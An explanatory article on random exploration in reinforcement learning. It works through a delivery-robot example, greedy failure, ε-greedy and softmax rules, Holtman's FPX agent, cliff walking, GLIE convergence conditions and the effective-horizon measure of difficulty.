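# Random exploration in agents that learn while they act: learning guarantees and safety costs

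## Why does an agent that learns from its own actions need to explore?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program or machine called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent starts out knowing little about its surroundings and sees only the results of the actions it takes. It therefore has to keep choosing between repeating the action that has worked best so far (exploitation) and trying a different one to learn what it does (exploration). Many agents are designed to act at random a small part of the time. Random action is easy to program, and under certain conditions it guarantees that the agent eventually learns, but it also wastes reward and in some settings does damage.

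### A robot and four doors

For example, a delivery robot stands in a lobby each morning with one parcel and four doors. The parcel arrives 60% of the time if the robot takes door A, 80% of the time if it takes door B, and never if it takes door C. Door D opens onto a stairwell that the robot cannot leave. The robot knows none of this at first.

The *state* is the agent's situation, here the lobby or the stairwell. An *action* is the choice of a door. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, 1 for a delivery and 0 for none. The *environment dynamics* give the probability of each next state for each state and action. In this building, doors A, B and C always bring the robot back to the lobby by the next morning, door D always puts it in the stairwell, and every action in the stairwell leaves it there. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The *observational record*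 is the stored list of states, actions and results from which the agent learns, with entries such as "lobby, door A, delivered".

The best policy is to take B every day. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses over some period compared with always acting optimally. A robot that takes A for 100 days has an expected regret of 20 deliveries.

In ordinary statistical learning, the learner receives a dataset at the start. Offline reinforcement learning works the same way: the learner studies a fixed record of past actions and never acts itself. If a previous robot had left a log of a thousand trips through A and B, ours could use it to pick B on its first morning. An online learning agent learns from the results of its own actions while it acts, so it has to collect its own data. If our robot goes through A one day, it learns nothing about B that day. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive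 Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who sees how patients respond to the treatments she prescribes, but never how they would have responded to the others. Her decisions affect what data she gets, and therefore how well she can compare treatments.

### How a greedy robot stops learning

The obvious policy is the greedy one. The robot estimates each door's value as the average reward it has received from that door, counts an untried door as zero, and chooses the door with the highest estimate. If it begins by trying A and B once each, there are four possible outcomes.

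| A, first trial | B, first trial | Probability | What the greedy robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | fails | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | takes A for ever |
| fails | works | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | takes B for ever |
| works | works | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | breaks the tie at random; later results decide |
| fails | fails | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | picks blindly among four zeros, D included |

In the 12% case, A's estimate is 1 and B's is 0, so the robot takes A. A's average drops on days when A fails, but it can never fall to zero because it includes at least one success. B's average stays at zero because only another trial of B could change it. The robot therefore never tries B again, and it loses 0.2 deliveries a day, or 73 a year, for as long as it runs.

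The true chance of ending up this way is higher than 12%. Suppose both doors work at first, and on the third day the robot breaks the tie by a coin toss, picks B and fails. B's average is then one half and A's is 1. The robot will stay with A as long as A's successes outnumber its failures. With a success rate of 60%, the probability that they always will is one third (1 − 0.4/0.6, a standard result on random walks). This sequence of events alone adds 1.6 percentage points to the 12%.

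The robot's record is accurate, and its estimate for A will settle near the correct value of 0.6. The error is in its estimate for B, which rests on the same single observation on day 3,000 as on day 3. In most of statistics, collecting more data corrects for a bad early sample. Here, the robot uses its estimates to choose a door and records only what happens at that door, so its new data are all about A and can't correct its estimate for B.

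*Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), describes how a greedy agent, which always takes the action that looks best so far, can leave the best action "starved of data" after some unlucky early samples. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) simulates a choice among three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with ten thousand runs for each of two algorithms. The greedy algorithm did not always settle on the 90% action, and its average regret per period did not shrink to zero. Thompson sampling, which explores, was choosing the best action by the thousandth period in the overwhelming majority of runs.

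One might hope that a longer trial period would fix this. With five trials of each door instead of one, the chance that B fails every time is 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,000. But B does not have to fail every time. It only has to start out with a lower average than A, and A's average then has to stay above B's. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, worked out how likely that is. Their setting is a line of customers who each read all earlier reviews of two products and buy the one with the better average, which amounts to a greedy algorithm. If N is the number of initial samples of each product and Δ is the true gap in quality, the probability that every customer buys the worse product is at least of the order of

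(1/√N) · exp(−c·N·Δ²),

where c is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. While N is small compared with 1/Δ², the exponential factor hardly matters and the bound falls only as 1/√N, so it takes four times as many samples to halve it. For doors A and B, 1/Δ² is 25. For two doors that differ by one percentage point it is 10,000.

The theorem also implies that expected regret grows in proportion to time, because the failure is permanent and has a fixed probability. The best exploring algorithms hold expected regret to the logarithm of time. Banihashem and colleagues found a similar failure rate for customers who mark down whatever they know little about. The proofs assume two options that reveal nothing about each other, and greedy agents do learn in some richer settings, for example when customers vary enough that their choices happen to provide the exploration. It is a little surprising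 that the result is so recent, since researchers had known for decades that greedy agents fail in special cases. Banihashem and colleagues say they know of no earlier general theorem.

The choice among doors A, B and C is a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after the slot machine, in which the agent has several actions and its situation never changes. Most environments have many states, and a greedy agent in them can miss whole regions as well as single actions. Q-learning, a widely used method, estimates the long-run value of every action in every state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the main guarantee for Q-learning assumes the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The guarantee does not apply if a greedy agent keeps going round the same few states, as it may do forever.

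### Incomplete learning

Statisticians and economists encountered this problem before machine learning researchers did, and they call it incomplete learning. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, trace it to Herbert Robbins, who noticed in 1952 that always sampling the bandit arm that looks best so far can leave the learner on a worse one. His remedy was forced exploration, in which the design makes the agent explore at a set rate, whatever it expects to gain. In his version, the learner departs from the greedy choice on a schedule fixed in advance.

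In a bandit problem, each option needs its own data, but the same trouble arises when a learner has only one unknown number to estimate and every observation could bear on it. The usual approach, *certainty equivalence*, is to estimate the unknown from all the data so far, act as if the estimate were exactly right, add the result to the data, and repeat. In 1976, Anderson and Taylor published simulations in which this routine, with least-squares estimates, found the true value. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, gave a counterexample in which the learner's inputs can drift to the edge of the permitted range and stay there, even though the right input lies elsewhere.

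Keskin and Zeevi show that no edge is needed. In their simplest example the response to an input x is

y = θx + noise,

where the true θ is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The learner wants to set x to θ − 1, so the right input is 1.5. Not knowing θ, it uses its current estimate minus one. Now suppose the estimate happens to land on 1. The input becomes 0, and an input of 0 produces pure noise whatever θ is. The least-squares estimate is the sum of all the products xy divided by the sum of all the x², and a period with x = 0 adds nothing to either sum. So the estimate stays at 1, the next input is 0 again, and learning has ended.

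The estimate is very unlikely to equal 1 exactly, but the learner can get stuck when it is only close to 1. The inputs are then small and reveal little about θ, so the estimate barely moves and the next input is small too. In 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 periods each, the estimate settled at 1 in 20% of runs. Those same runs were still stuck there when Keskin and Zeevi extended the simulations to 30,000 periods. They prove that this happens with positive probability for any true value of θ other than the uninformative one. They also show that the estimate converges to the true value if the sum of the squared inputs grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if the sum levels off.

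The model applies to drug dosing if x is the departure from a drug's standard dose, whose average effect the physician already knows. If the physician's estimates keep leading back to the standard dose, the physician learns nothing new about how patients respond to a change. Electricity pricing has the same structure. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) considers a utility that estimates how its customers react to prices and then sets each price as though the estimate were correct. Those prices may reveal information too slowly, and the utility can end up with a wrong model of demand that remains consistent with its own sales.

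How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the agent will be able to use what it finds out, so it should not always go on until it knows the truth. A robot in its last week of service has little reason to try B again, but one with ten years ahead of it has good reason to, since a few wasted mornings could lead to 0.2 extra deliveries a day for a decade. In 1974 Michael Rothschild found that a perfectly rational bandit player that values later rewards less than earlier ones also stops sampling the best arm with positive probability. McLennan and a co-author find the same thing in a more general model. A purely short-sighted agent can fall into what they call a "learning trap", and so can an agent that weighs the value of experiments, if it discounts the future heavily enough.

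### Dual control and persistent excitation

Engineers who design controllers for aircraft or chemical plants face the same problem. In 1960 Alexander Fel'dbaum developed the theory of *dual control*, in which the controller of an unfamiliar system must both steer it as well as present knowledge allows and disturb it enough to learn how it behaves. A driver in an unfamiliar car does both when she brakes a little harder than the traffic requires to learn how the brakes respond. Fel'dbaum showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best balance between the two. This method works backwards from the last step to find the best action for every situation that could arise.

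In practice the number of situations is too large, because what the controller has learned so far counts as part of the situation. Even with only doors A, B and C, the robot could finish 100 days with any of about 97 million tallies of successes and failures. Engineers therefore settle for approximations. A common one is to add a small random signal, called dither, to the input that looks best.

A related requirement, *persistent excitation*, is that the inputs keep varying enough for the data to identify the system. Keskin and Zeevi's condition on the sum of squared inputs is similar. They call it a classical observation that estimates converge to the truth if the designer forces the variation in the inputs to keep growing at a suitable rate. The greedy robot stuck on A does not meet the requirement because its input never varies.

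### Why the exploring is so often random

Exploration does not have to be random. Robbins, for example, proposed a timetable. Randomness became the common choice for practical reasons, mainly simplicity. The usual form is the *ε-greedy* policy, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy one. Adding this to any greedy agent takes a couple of lines of code. With ε at 10% and four doors, the robot stuck on A would try B about once in 40 days, and sooner or later B's average would overtake A's. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore write that simple strategies in general are rarely, if ever, the best choice, but are reasonable and easy to compute. According to Foster and Rakhlin, random perturbation was also the default in deep reinforcement learning, where the agent's estimates come from a large neural network.

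Random action also works when the agent does not track how uncertain its estimates are. The robot does not have to record that its estimate for B rests on one trial, or that it has never opened C. This is convenient when the estimates come from a neural network, which does not count how often each action has been tried.

Random exploration also helps with evaluating other policies. Under an ε-greedy policy, every action has a known chance of being taken on every occasion, and an analyst who has stored those chances can later use the record to estimate how a different policy would have done. Exploring on a fixed schedule gives up this advantage, and the schedule can also coincide with a pattern in the environment. For example, a robot that tests B every seventh day always tests it on the same day of the week, so it doesn't learn whether B works differently on other days.

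*Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, points out that ε-greedy, though simple, treats all actions other than the best one alike, however poor some of them look. Even after a hundred failures, the robot still tries C once in 40 days, and it is just as likely to try D, which it can only do once.

Directed exploration instead targets what the agent is uncertain about, usually by one of two methods. With *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, the agent estimates the highest value each action could plausibly have given the evidence, and takes the action with the highest estimate. With *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws a random value for each action, with values drawn more often the more likely they are given the evidence, and takes the action with the highest draw.

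Both methods would rescue the robot from the 12% case. Suppose it uses Thompson sampling, considers only A and B, and starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After one success at A and one failure at B, it would have a one-in-six chance of choosing B the next morning. That chance would fall if B kept failing and rise if it worked. Optimism can still fail if the designer only sets the initial estimates high and lets the agent act greedily. As the same textbook warns, a run of bad luck can then push a good action's estimate so low that it never recovers. An optimistic robot would also open D early on because it knew nothing about it.

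Unlike ε-greedy, both methods also need a numerical measure of the agent's uncertainty about each action. With four doors, counting how often the agent has tried each one is enough. Such a measure is much harder to define for a neural network, and researchers have tried many substitutes, including bonuses for rarely visited states and for surprising observations. Foster and Rakhlin consider it still unclear how much such deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains.

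## How is random exploration written into the definition of an agent?

The ε-greedy rule specifies only how an agent chooses a single action. It doesn't specify what the agent records, how it learns from the record, or whether its plans account for future random actions. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives a definition that covers all of this and is short enough to go through line by line. He wrote it to study safety mechanisms for hypothetical machines with human-level general intelligence, but he left the learning method open, so the model fits a delivery robot just as well.

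### The learning world and the planning world

Holtman describes an agent with two diagrams. The *learning world* is the environment in which the agent really acts. Its dynamics, which he writes as S, give the probability S(s′, s, a) that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. After each step the agent adds one triple to its observational record:

(new state, old state, action).

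If the robot's state includes whether the last parcel arrived, a successful delivery at door A adds the triple "lobby with parcel delivered, lobby, door A" to the record. The triple omits the reward because a reward function R, supplied by the designer, computes it from the states. The record can start empty or with a long list of triples from earlier runs in the same environment or in a simulator.

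A *learning function*, ℒ, turns the record o into a predicted dynamics, L = ℒ(o). For the robot, ℒ could count successes. If A has worked on six mornings out of ten, L gives it a 60% chance of working. For other agents, ℒ could train a neural network. Holtman calls ℒ a *perfect* learner if, from some time step on, L equals S exactly with probability 1. This is possible in some toy worlds and generally impossible in complex ones. Even the counting robot is not a perfect learner, because an estimate of exactly 60% changes with the next trial.

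Holtman therefore also defines a *reasonable* learner, for which L only has to be a good enough approximation of S from some time step on. The designer decides what is good enough, for example by setting a minimum score on a test that compares L with S. Read strictly, this definition still excludes a robot that counts successes, because the approximation has to be good with probability 1 by a fixed time step and the robot always has a small chance of a long misleading run. The robot would meet the definition if "probability 1" were replaced with "probability close to 1".

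The agent then uses L to build a *planning world*, a simulation of its future that starts from the current state and uses L in place of S. In this simulation it looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Holtman writes this policy as π*ₚ. The agent takes the policy's first action in the learning world, records the result, computes a new L and builds a new planning world. This is his factual planning agent, FP. The version with random exploration is FPX:

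π(o, s) = a random action, if a random number between 0 and 1 is at most X;
π(o, s) = π*ₚ(s), otherwise.

When X is 0.1, FPX on average spends one step in ten acting at random instead of following its plan. This is the ε-greedy rule, except that on the other steps FPX follows a full plan rather than taking the action with the highest estimated value.

Holtman includes random actions mainly so that the record eventually represents the entire dynamics of the environment, though this does not happen in every environment. He also says they help eliminate predictions that ignore the agent's action. Suppose the robot has only ever taken door A. Its record fits the prediction that door A delivers 60% of the time, but it fits equally well the prediction that 60% of parcels arrive whichever door the robot takes. If L is the second prediction, the doors do not differ in the planning world. Holtman's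 own example is a lookup table that stores what came after each past state and ignores the action. He argues that a preference for simpler predictions usually eliminates such tables if the record is large, and especially if it contains random actions. In the robot's case, a few random mornings at door C, where no parcel ever arrives, would be evidence against the prediction that doors make no difference.

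X is a constant, so FPX explores at the same rate in its tenth year as in its first week. An earlier design, in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), uses a function of time, G(t), which typically falls as the agent gets older. The agent acts at random when its random number is at most G(t). If G(t) is 1/t, for example, the robot is certain to act at random on day 1 and has a 10% chance of doing so on day 10. It would average about 7.5 random days in its first thousand, compared with about 100 at a constant rate of 0.1.

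### FPX plans as if it will never act at random again

The planning world consists of the current state, the predicted dynamics L, the reward function R and the discount factor γ. X is not in it. The value that the agent assigns to a state s is

V(s) = maxₐ Σ L(s′, s, a) · [R + γ·V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum appears again inside V(s′), and so on, so the calculation assumes that the agent takes the best action at every future step. FPX will not do that. With four actions and X at 0.1, a random draw happens to pick the planned action a quarter of the time, so the agent departs from its plan on 7.5% of steps. It gets through a ten-step plan without a departure only 46% of the time.

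More data would not correct this. Each triple contains the action the agent took, random or not, so even a perfect L would predict only what follows an action and not how the agent chooses it. The triples are also samples of the agent's own behaviour. Holtman points out that a second learning system could use them to model the agent's policy, but none of his agents use such a model in their planning.

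After a random step, FPX builds a new planning world from wherever it has ended up, so not much is lost if the step did little harm. But FPX plans as if it will execute every step perfectly, which matters when the best-looking plan runs close to something dangerous.

### Other rules for acting at random

An ε-greedy agent with n actions takes the greedy one with probability 1 − ε + ε/n and each of the others with probability ε/n. *Softmax* choice, also called Boltzmann choice, makes the probabilities depend on the estimated values Q(s, a):

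P(a) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b)).

The number β is the inverse temperature. At zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches the greedy one. Suppose the robot estimates door A at 0.6, door B at 0.8, and C and D at zero. The rules then give these probabilities:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.5% | 92.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| softmax, β = 10 | 11.9% | 88.0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
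| softmax, β = 1 | 30.1% | 36.8% | 16.5% | 16.5% |

At β = 10, the robot explores the close competitor almost exclusively, which addresses the complaint that ε-greedy treats all non-greedy actions alike. But softmax considers only the estimates, not how much evidence supports them. The robot that is stuck on A and rates B at zero after one failure would try B only about once in 400 days at β = 10, compared with once in 40 under ε-greedy.

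Both rules can be applied to a finished plan or finished estimates, as in FPX. A designer can instead write the randomness into the problem as a constraint that every action must have a probability of at least ε/n in every state. Textbooks call policies that satisfy this constraint ε-soft, and the ε-greedy policies are the closest of these to greedy. The agent looks for the best ε-soft policy, so it takes its own random actions into account when it optimises, but it cannot choose how many there are.

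Many neural-network policies have no fixed floor. The network outputs a positive probability for each action, and the agent draws from them. Training can push some of these probabilities very close to zero, and then exploration fades out whether or not the designer wanted it to. A common remedy is an *entropy bonus*. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ P(a)·log P(a).

The entropy H of the agent's action probabilities is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The designer adds τ·H to the reward at every step, where τ sets the size of the bonus, and the agent maximises the total. Developers also use such bonuses when training language models.

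For a single choice like the robot's, the best policy under an entropy bonus is exactly softmax with β = 1/τ. With τ = 0.1, the robot takes B on 88% of mornings. Its expected number of deliveries is 0.776 and its bonus is 0.037, for a total of 0.813, which is more than the 0.8 it would get by always taking B. The randomness is therefore part of what the agent optimises. The robot would keep trying A even if it knew the exact value of every door, because the bonus rewards variety whether or not the agent learns anything from it. In problems with many steps, the values in the softmax formula include the effects of future bonuses and random actions, so the agent plans for them.

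### Cliff walking

Whether ε-greedy exploration enters the agent's estimates depends on the learning rule. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b),

which assumes the best available action comes next. The SARSA algorithm moves it towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent really takes next, random or not. (The name spells out state, action, reward, state, action.) Q-learning is an *off-policy* method: it estimates the value of the best policy while the agent follows another. SARSA is *on-policy*, so its estimates describe the policy that the agent is following, exploration included.

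The textbook cliff-walking example shows the difference this makes. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. The shortest path takes 13 steps: up one square, along the edge of the cliff, and down to the goal. With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learns this path and occasionally falls off. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward per trip while both agents are exploring.

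The agent loses roughly 45 points per completed trip on the short path along the cliff edge and 20 on the long path along the top row. On each of the ten squares along the edge, the agent moves at random with probability 0.1, and a quarter of random moves go down, so the chance of a fall is 0.025 per square. The starting square carries the same risk because the cliff lies to its right. The chance of getting past all eleven squares is 0.975¹¹, or about 76%, so about 24% of attempts end in a fall. (This leaves out random steps up or back, which change the figure only slightly.) Since the agent starts again after each fall, it falls about 0.32 times per completed trip, which adds 32 points to the 13 lost for the steps. The long path takes 17 steps, and on the top row the agent would need three bad moves in a row to fall. That leaves only the risk at the starting square, which adds 2 or 3 points.

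When the agent falls from an edge square, Q-learning lowers its estimate for stepping *down* from that square. The fall doesn't affect its estimate for walking *into* the square, because that estimate depends on the maximum over the actions available there, and stepping down is never the maximum. SARSA's estimate for walking into the square includes the falls. At 2.5 points per square, walking along ten edge squares loses about 25 points, far more than a detour of four steps.

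The short path that Q-learning learns is better for an agent that has stopped exploring. If the designer gradually reduced ε to zero, both agents would end up on it. SARSA's safer path is preferable as long as the agent keeps taking random actions.

### Planning with the random actions included

FPX has the same blind spot as Q-learning, and a small change to its planning world would remove it. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, study agents that follow their own policy with probability 1 − α and a fixed exploring policy, such as uniform random action, with probability α. They replace the real environment with a surrogate in which the random actions are part of the dynamics:

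(1 − α)·S(s′, s, a) + α·(the average of S(s′, s, b) over the exploring policy's actions b),

and they blend the rewards in the same way. The best policy in the surrogate is the best policy for an agent that will keep exploring at rate α in the real environment. To apply this to FPX, a designer would set α to X and blend L and R in the planning world.

The price is a bias away from the policy that would be best without exploration. Shani and colleagues bound the total loss. Let K be the largest amount that an agent can lose, in any state, by taking one action from the exploring policy and acting optimally ever after. If the agent's value estimates in the surrogate are off by at most δ, then its loss compared with optimal behaviour is at most

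α·K/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)·γ·δ/(1 − γ).

A higher α makes the first term larger and the second smaller, because an agent that often acts at random relies less on its estimates. On the cliff grid, ignoring discounting, one uniformly random move loses the agent 26 to 29 points on an edge square, but less than 1 point on the top-row squares above the cliff. Shani and colleagues also allow α to vary from state to state, in which case the bias depends on the largest product of exploration rate and loss in any state. A designer who knows where the cliffs are can turn exploration down near them and leave it high elsewhere, but a new agent doesn't have that knowledge.

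Shani and colleagues prove that a policy learned in this way does at least as well when the designer later reduces the rate of random action or switches it off. They also show that this guarantee fails for agents that choose continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, and explore by adding bell-shaped random noise to them. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, the modified algorithms performed better than the originals.

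The exploration rate can also depend on what the agent does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes a grid with a piece of gold and a flask of whisky. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves mostly at random and takes far longer to reach the gold. An off-policy learner evaluates drinking as if it could then walk straight to the gold, ignoring the random moves that make this unlikely. SARSA learns that drinking leads to poor results. An agent that planned with a fixed exploration rate would also miss the danger, because drinking changes that rate.

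In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), the whisky instead makes the environment replace the agent's chosen action with a random one 90% of the time, leaving the agent's own exploration setting unchanged. For an agent like FPX, the effect would depend on which action is recorded. If the record holds the action the agent chose, L will come to include the randomness, and the plan will allow for it. If it holds the action that was carried out, L will not include the randomness, and FPX will plan as though its chosen actions were always carried out.

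### Exploration in problems too large to cover

All these definitions specify how an agent acts at random, but not what counts as having explored. For a small problem, an obvious criterion is that the agent has tried every action in every state often enough to estimate the results. The cliff grid has 37 squares on which the agent can act and four moves on each, so there are 148 combinations to try.

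Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, argue that this answer does not carry over to problems with infinitely many states or actions, and is of little practical use in very large finite ones. They also point out that some learning methods, such as evolution strategies, never estimate the value of an action in a state. These methods vary a whole policy, measure the total reward each variant collects, and move towards the better ones. They have matched more conventional methods on many common problems. They too get stuck without exploration, even though they have no table of states and actions to fill in, so filling one in can't be the whole point of exploring.

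Raisbeck and colleagues propose to call a method explorative if it influences which policies the learner tries in order to collect information. They also define a measure of how different two policies are that doesn't refer to reward. It adds up how differently the two policies would act in the situations that some reference policy encounters, giving less weight to later situations. Two policies that differ only in situations they never reach count as the same. On the cliff grid, for example, two policies that both walk the edge path without random moves would be identical even if they chose different moves in every square of the top row. Raisbeck and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions on the reward, policies that are close by this measure also have close expected rewards.

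The word "purpose" is the weak point, because a random action by FPX and a random fault in a robot's motor can have the same probabilities and effects, and only the designer's intention makes the action exploration. The distance measure avoids this problem, but by itself it doesn't indicate when a learner has explored enough.

*Exploration Potential* (2016) defines a measure of how much an agent has left to explore in a class of possible environments, giving weight to what matters for reward. An agent learns to act optimally in the limit, across the whole class, if and only if this quantity goes to zero. The designer doesn't have to list the states to visit, but does have to specify the class of environments in advance.

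## Does random exploration make the record cover the whole environment?

According to Holtman, random exploration ensures that the observational record "will eventually represent the entire dynamics" of the environment. This holds in finite, unchanging environments without traps, though full coverage can take longer than any agent will run. In other environments, the record can remain incomplete however long the agent explores.

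### Finite environments without traps

An ε-greedy agent with a fixed ε will take every action in every state infinitely often if the environment has finitely many states and actions, its dynamics never change, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes traps such as door D, so for this section, door D is bricked up.

In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) prove in two steps that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. First, if the agent keeps coming back to a state, it takes each of that state's m actions infinitely often, because each has a probability of at least ε/m on every visit. Second, suppose the agent kept coming back to only some of the states. Because the agent can get from any state to any other, at least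 one state in that group must have an action that sometimes leads out of it. The agent takes that action infinitely often, so it leaves the group infinitely often. Only finitely many states are outside the group, so the agent must keep coming back to at least one of them, which contradicts the assumption.

If an agent tries an action in a state infinitely many times, the share of trials that end in each next state converges to the true probability. A robot that learns by counting will therefore get arbitrarily close to the true dynamics. FPX will too if it learns by counting, because its exploration rate never falls.

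The convergence theorem for Q-learning relies on the same kind of coverage. Each new result moves the algorithm's estimate for a state and action part of the way towards a new value, and the step size α sets how far. With probability 1, the estimates converge to the true optimal values if

- the states and actions are finite in number and each pair has its own entry in a table;
- the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often;
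- for each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum;
- the rewards have finite variance and the discount factor γ is below 1.

A step size of 1/n on the nth trial of a pair meets the third condition. The steps add up to infinity, so an estimate can move any distance from a wrong starting value, and their squares have a finite sum, so the effect of noise shrinks to zero. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) traces the first proof to Watkins, who outlined it in 1989 and published a fuller version with Dayan in 1992. The theorem assumes that the agent explores enough, and the designer must ensure that it does. Kearns and Singh remarked in 1998 that the classical convergence results take some exploration policy as given.

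### Exploring for ever while becoming greedy

The theorem covers the agent's estimates but not its behaviour. With ε fixed at 0.1, a Q-learning agent goes on taking random actions long after its estimates are good. Singh and colleagues therefore define a class of policies they call GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". A GLIE policy meets two conditions:

1. In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
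2. In the limit, it takes the greedy action with probability 1.

An agent that uses Q-learning with a GLIE policy converges to the optimal values and optimal behaviour. Singh and colleagues prove the same for SARSA. If ε stays fixed, SARSA converges instead to the best policy among those that explore at that rate.

To meet both conditions, ε has to fall to zero, but slowly. For example, ε = c/n(s) works, where c is between 0 and 1 and n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops exploring. With c/n(s)², the sum would be finite, and the agent would eventually stop exploring.

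But the sum grows very slowly. With c at 0.9 and three doors, the robot would make on average 2.2 exploratory trials of door B in its first thousand mornings and 4.3 in its first million (about 2,700 years). A robot that had rejected B after one failure could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still deliver through A for its whole working life.

### Twenty steps in a row

Random exploration takes much longer to reach distant states. Imagine a chain of 20 steps in which one action moves the agent forward one step and the other returns it to the start. The chain is finite and has no traps, so the guarantee applies. An agent that picks actions at random moves forward 20 times in a row with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. It needs about 2.1 million actions on average to reach the end for the first time.

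An ε-greedy agent can do far worse than that. If returning to the start gives a small reward, the agent may learn to rate returning as the best action at every position. With ε at 0.1, it then moves forward with probability 0.05, so its chance of 20 forward steps in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶. At a billion actions per second, it would need more than three billion years on average to make 20 in a row.

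Directed exploration solves the chain quickly. A *count bonus* adds an artificial reward for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given state, for example 1/√n after n trials. The agent treats the bonus like any other reward, so a bonus at position 12 raises the value of moving forward from position 11, then from position 10, and so on back to the start. The agent can therefore plan a whole run towards the untried part of the chain. Counting without planning would not help, because an agent that took whichever action it had tried less often in its current position would move forward on only half its visits to each position, and would again need about a million attempts.

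R-MAX is a directed algorithm of this kind. It assumes that anything it has not tried is as good as possible and plans accordingly. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) note in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that R-MAX needs at most S·A·T steps in deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps in an episode. For the chain, the limit is 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 steps.

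Some environments are slow to explore with any method. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if only one sequence of T actions earns a reward and nothing along the way indicates which one, any algorithm may have to try about half of all Aᵀ sequences. The chain, by contrast, has only 20 positions from which to act, so it is hard only for an agent that cannot plan its exploration.

### Why random exploration works on many benchmarks

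Given these numbers, random exploration works surprisingly often. To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues built a collection of 155 deterministic environments from standard benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 gridworlds. They shortened some of the games so that a program could list every state, of which the largest environments had tens of millions. With complete tables, they could calculate exactly how hard each environment should be under different theories and compare this with how long real algorithms took.

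Two common neural-network methods, DQN and PPO, each ran for five million steps. DQN is a version of Q-learning, and PPO adjusts a policy's action probabilities directly. DQN found an optimal policy in 117 of the environments and PPO in 95.

An action's value under the random policy is the average total reward an agent gets by taking that action now and acting at random for the rest of the episode. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest such value is optimal. Whether an environment had this property was the best clue to whether PPO would succeed in it. PPO succeeded in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

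On the 20-step chain, this calculation gives the right answer but is useless in practice, because almost every random run ends with no reward and the agent sees no difference between the two actions. In many games, though, a good first move noticeably improves the average score even if every later move is random. The agent can learn that move from a modest number of random runs, keep it, and then learn the next move the same way.

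The *effective horizon* turns this into a measure of difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues define it with a simple algorithm called GORP. At each time step, GORP tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with m runs of random behaviour, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. Over an episode of T steps this takes T²·Aᵏ·m steps of experience. The effective horizon is

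H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k),

where m_k is the smallest number of random runs that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The total experience is then T²·Aᴴ. H is roughly the number of steps the agent has to search exhaustively, with the random runs converted into extra steps of search.

For the 20-step chain, H is about 20, which is no improvement on the worst case. If every correct action earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one earns nothing, H is small and hardly grows with the length of the episode. It stays small even if the agent receives all the reward at the end, because the random runs continue to the end of the episode. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved that environment in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst case for an environment of that size is about 10²⁵ steps.

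The table shows how well several measures predicted learning times across the collection. The correlations are between the predicted and actual rankings of difficulty. The last column gives the factor by which a typical prediction for PPO was off.

| Predicted difficulty | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion |
| time for a random agent to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million |
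| S·A·T, for directed exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| search depth needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 |
| effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |

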